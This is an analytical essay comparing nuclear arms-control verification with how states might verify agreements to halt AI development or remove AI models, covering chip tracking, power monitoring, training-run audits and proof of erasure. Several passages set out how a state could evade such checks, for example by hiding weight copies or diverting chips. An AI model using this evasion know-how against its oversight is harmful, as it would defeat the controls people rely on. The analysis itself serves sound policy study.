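The INF Treaty eventually collapsed. Russia developed a banned cruise missile and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, blames the end of inspections in 2001, which left suspicions that nobody could settle. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) puts more weight on worsening relations and Russian ambitions than on the treaty's design. Continued inspections might not have saved the treaty anyway, because the short-notice visits covered only declared sites and a new missile could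 have been somewhere else.

### South Africa's missing record

South Africa took apart its six nuclear bombs and a partly built seventh in 1990 and 1991, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also destroyed most of the design documents. President F. W. de Klerk told the public about the programme only in March 1993, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never saw a complete weapon and had to work out what had existed.

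The agency's inspectors verified South Africa's disarmament largely by checking records. They used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and compared that with the amount the government declared. They also visited former weapons sites, talked to staff, and checked that the government had destroyed or converted the specialised equipment. Mayhew and colleagues describe the access as unprecedented. By 1995, four years after South Africa's inspection agreement took effect, the agency had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that the programme had survived.

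This wording was careful, because finding no sign of a hidden bomb does not prove there is none. The conclusion is believable mainly because the programme was small, the government badly wanted to be believed, and uranium can be accounted for. A plant can make only so much from a given amount of raw material, and a missing kilogram shows up as a discrepancy in the records. Copying a model's weights uses up no material, so the same method would not reveal an extra copy. The agency also confirmed that South Africa had destroyed the programme's software, a check that Mayhew and colleagues think would be much harder today.

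Former staff remained a risk. Sixteen of them threatened to sell what they knew, but later admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms.

A state that wants others to believe it has drawn down can save them much of this work by inviting them in before it destroys anything. If it can't do that, it can at least preserve purchase records, access logs and test results. Those records may be sensitive, so a neutral third party could hold them under seal.

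### Which steps last and which ones can be checked

Mayhew and colleagues divide nuclear disarmament into nine steps and rate how much each adds to irreversibility. They also discuss how easy each step is to check, but don't score it. The table shows the irreversibility ratings alongside the ease of checking. Most of the rebuild times are for an arsenal of ten or more weapons.

| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Time to undo it | How hard it is to check |
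|---|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and bombers | Limited | Short | Satellites could see a large-scale reversal |
| Store warheads or their cores (pits) under watch | Limited | Short | Storage sites are extremely secret, and no treaty has covered this |
| Destroy the pits | Moderate | Months to a year if the pit factory survives | Inspectors must not see the design |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years | Secret production is hard to detect |
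| Destroy or disable pit factories | Significant | Several years | Visits work at known sites; 3D printing may make secret ones easier |
| Make the nuclear material unusable | Significant | At least two to five years | Proven for uranium; states still disagree about plutonium |
| Close military plants that make the material | Significant | About five years, or less with civil plants | Converted plants need permanent inspection |
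| Stop funding design laboratories | Significant | Not estimated | Civil research offers cover, and budgets are hard to follow |
| Close civil enrichment and reprocessing plants too | Significant | Five to ten years or more | Fairly easy, since any such plant is a violation |

These are expert judgements, based on a technical analysis by one of the three researchers, so the times are rough and the pattern is more useful than the figures. Closing every enrichment and reprocessing plant would be the hardest step to undo and one of the easiest to check, but states are also least likely to accept it, because many depend on nuclear power. Mayhew and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed officials from 17 states, three of them nuclear powers. Most wanted a legally binding treaty with inspections for nearly every step, though the sample is too small to represent the treaty's whole membership.

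Closing large data centres would be the closest AI counterpart to closing civil enrichment plants. Data centres are visible from satellites and take years to rebuild, but hospitals, banks and shops use them too. Putting a model's weights in a guarded vault is more like storing warheads under watch, because it is quick to reverse. Another weakness is that copies of the weights may exist outside the vault.

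### Wanting a lasting agreement and a way out

Governments want a rival's promises to be permanent and their own to be flexible, which Rodgers and Williams call the "irreversibility paradox". Inspections and destruction make an agreement last, but they make it harder for a state to respond if the world becomes more dangerous. The usual compromise is a withdrawal clause. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* explains that the INF Treaty let either party leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk. Most arms control treaties have similar wording.

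Rodgers and Williams compared six agreements and concluded, on mixed evidence, that the more flexible ones lasted longer. When they wrote, the only one of the six still working reasonably well was the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system. But the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for as long as it was a party, so survival is a poor measure of success. The six cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of flexibility.

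Insisting on irreversibility can make an agreement harder to keep. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium by turning it into reactor fuel or mixing it with radioactive waste. When the American fuel plant went far over budget, Washington proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it. Russia complained that somebody could dig it up again, and suspended the agreement. Relations were already bad, so the technical objection was probably not the only reason.

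The notice period is the weak point of a withdrawal clause for AI. The INF Treaty's six months' notice was useful warning because a country that had destroyed its missiles needed years to design and build new ones. A state with a hidden archive could restore an AI tool within days of giving notice, or before giving it. A withdrawal clause for AI would therefore also need a physical delay. For example, the parties could dismantle the secure computers that ran the tools, so that a state leaving the agreement would have to buy and install new ones.

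### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to defeat the state they are inspecting. They think fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

They set this out in a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for time, the first state will keep an agreement if

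chance of getting caught × reward lost ≥ expected net gain from cheating

The chance of getting caught is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, in which case everyone finds out, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. In an invented example, a state expects to gain 40 from cheating but loses a reward worth 100 if caught. If λ is 10% and τ is 20%, its expected loss is 28, so it will cheat. If inspections raise τ to 60%, the expected loss rises to 64 and the agreement holds.

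But the agreement must also be safe for the state that lets inspectors in. If the inspectors learn where its air defences are weak, the monitoring state may gain more by attacking than by complying. When no level of access satisfies both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if neither side wants an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq had little left to hide but obstructed inspections because it believed the United States was using them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not agree to limits without them. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. The INF inspections were an exception,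 but they also fit the argument because watching missiles being destroyed taught inspectors little that would help their side win a war.

Engineers have tried to get around the problem with devices that confirm specific facts without revealing anything else. In a project that ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a detector for plutonium in sealed containers. It measured radiation and showed only a yes or a no on whether the contents were plutonium, were weapons-grade and weighed more than an agreed amount. The host wanted to take the device apart to make sure that it could not be used to spy, but the inspectors could then no longer be sure that the host had not rigged it. Mayhew and colleagues report that the project ended without resolving this conflict.

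AI makes this dilemma worse. An inspector who copies a model's weights leaves with a working component, whereas one who has seen a warhead would still have to build it. The records of a military AI system may also contain target lists, sources and known weaknesses in the rival's networks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use and by how deeply the technology is embedded in both sectors. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is deeply embedded in both sectors. Inspectors therefore need more access, and each visit exposes more information unrelated to the agreement.

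Politics can occasionally make governments more willing to accept such risks. Vaynman's new book on arms control, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), attributes some agreements to the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest. If so, inspection methods need to be ready beforehand, because the opportunity may be brief.

### Why nobody can show that a model is gone

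A model with one trillion weights, compressed to one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. A state could wipe every declared computer in front of inspectors and still keep a hidden copy, and no search of the country could rule that out.

Inspectors could verify missile cuts more easily than they can verify the removal of an AI model, because the number of missiles was fixed. If the Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s and inspectors saw 654 destroyed, it could only have cheated by leaving some off the original list, and each of those would have needed a launcher, a crew and somewhere to hide from satellites. A model can be copied any number of times, and a stored copy needs no crew.

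A hidden copy is useless without computers, data and skilled staff. These are easier to observe, and researchers have proposed several ways to look for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent survey, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but many of the tools have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

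### What inspectors could check

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to their buyers. A full count would show how much computing power a country has, and so the largest model it could train or the number of users it could serve. But inspectors could miss smuggled chips, older chips that nobody tracked, and computers rented abroad. Counting needs no new technology, while electronic tracking is newer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest supplier, had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it would help honest owners prove where their chips are more than it would expose dishonest ones.

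**Power use.** A data centre with 100,000 AI chips needs about 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, which is hard to hide. Since 2025, Epoch AI has estimated the size of large American data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements, partly by looking at their cooling equipment. This is the most mature verification method, and it requires no access to the site. It shows roughly how large a data centre is and whether it is being expanded, but not whether its chips are selecting targets or answering customers' questions. A meter on the supply line would measure power use more precisely, but it wouldn't show what the chips are used for either.

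**Declared training runs.** A developer can save a model at regular intervals during training and keep a record of the data used between one save and the next. An inspector then picks a few intervals, repeats the training and checks that the results match. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, combined with tracking of chips. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals, of which the developer has faked 10%. An inspector who repeats 30 chosen at random has a

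1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer has faked only 1%, the chance falls to about 26%. The method can establish that a declared run happened as described, but it gives no information about runs that nobody declared. Repeating the training also requires the weights and the data, so it would have to take place on a computer that both sides trust, and they would face the same argument over rigged equipment as the designers of the plutonium detector. Researchers have tried parts of the method on small models, but no two states have used it on each other.

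Inspectors can interview engineers, compare job titles with declared projects and offer protection to anyone who reports a violation. Large secret programmes are more likely to be exposed this way. If each of 200 people involved independently has a 1% chance of reporting the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With ten people it is under 10%, and one or two people are enough to keep a hidden copy. These techniques are old and well understood, but they depend on people being able to speak safely. If a state punishes informers' families, few people will report violations, whatever protection the agreement offers.

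**Proof of erasure.** An inspector can verify that a device no longer holds a model without looking at what was on it. In 2010, the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described how to do this for small devices such as sensors. The inspector sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, then asks for a checksum calculated from all of that data and a fresh secret key. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept any of its old contents would have had to discard some of the new data and could not calculate the correct checksum.

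Filling one terabyte over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. The proof fails if the device has more memory than its owner declared, or if it can secretly ask another computer for help. It is therefore much harder to apply to a data centre, where thousands of chips and disks are connected to one another, than to a sensor on a bench. Engineers would have to disconnect each machine and establish its true capacity first. Even a perfect result would cover only that machine, and say nothing about the memory card in the drawer.

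None of these checks is convincing alone, but a state that cheats has to get past all of them. If it hid a large number of chips, it would have to explain the electricity they used and trust its staff to keep the secret. Together, the checks work well against large projects but poorly against small ones.

### Halting development and removing a system from use

That difference in size separates two kinds of agreement. States could agree to stop developing more powerful models, or to stop using a system they already have. A rough calculation shows how much easier the first is to check. Training a model takes about six operations for each weight and each piece of text, so a model with one trillion weights that learns from 20 trillion pieces of text needs

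6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 116 days to train the model and draw about 42 megawatts. The finished model can run on a single eight-chip Nvidia server of the 2025 generation, which has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the one-terabyte model. That server would fit in an office basement and draws about 14 kilowatts. The training site uses 3,000 times as much power.

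A rival's intelligence service has some chance of noticing whether a platform such as Maven has gone, because a system with over 100,000 users needs many machines, network links and trained staff. A tool that a dozen specialists use to break into foreign networks would leave hardly any trace. Verified removal is therefore most realistic for the most widely used systems, but rivals may most fear the tools that only a few people use.

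If inspectors verifying a halt can account for a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5%, the owner could divert 5,000 chips and finish the same training run in just under two years. Better training methods would shorten that time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After two halvings, the 5,000 chips would need about six months. A limit on computing would therefore have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to measure more precisely each time. Developers can also improve an existing model with far less computing than it took to train.

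Demand for verification tools has so far come mainly from people worried about AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Chip counts, power measurements and checks on training runs would serve that purpose well, but they would do much less to confirm that an army had stopped using a model it already had.

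A successful halt to AI development would make it more rewarding to cheat on an agreement to remove existing models. While development continues, a hidden copy of an old model loses much of its value as newer ones overtake it. If development stops, the copy stays close to the best available. States that want both agreements would have to assume that the other side has kept a copy, and retire only what they could safely give up if it had.

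States can reduce the danger that a rival has secretly kept a capability it agreed to give up. Before two states retire their tools for finding software flaws, for example, each could run its own tool on its own networks and repair the flaws it finds. If the two tools are similar, any copy the rival has secretly kept will then find much less to attack. This requires no inspectors and reveals no secrets, but the repairs have to continue for as long as the software keeps changing.
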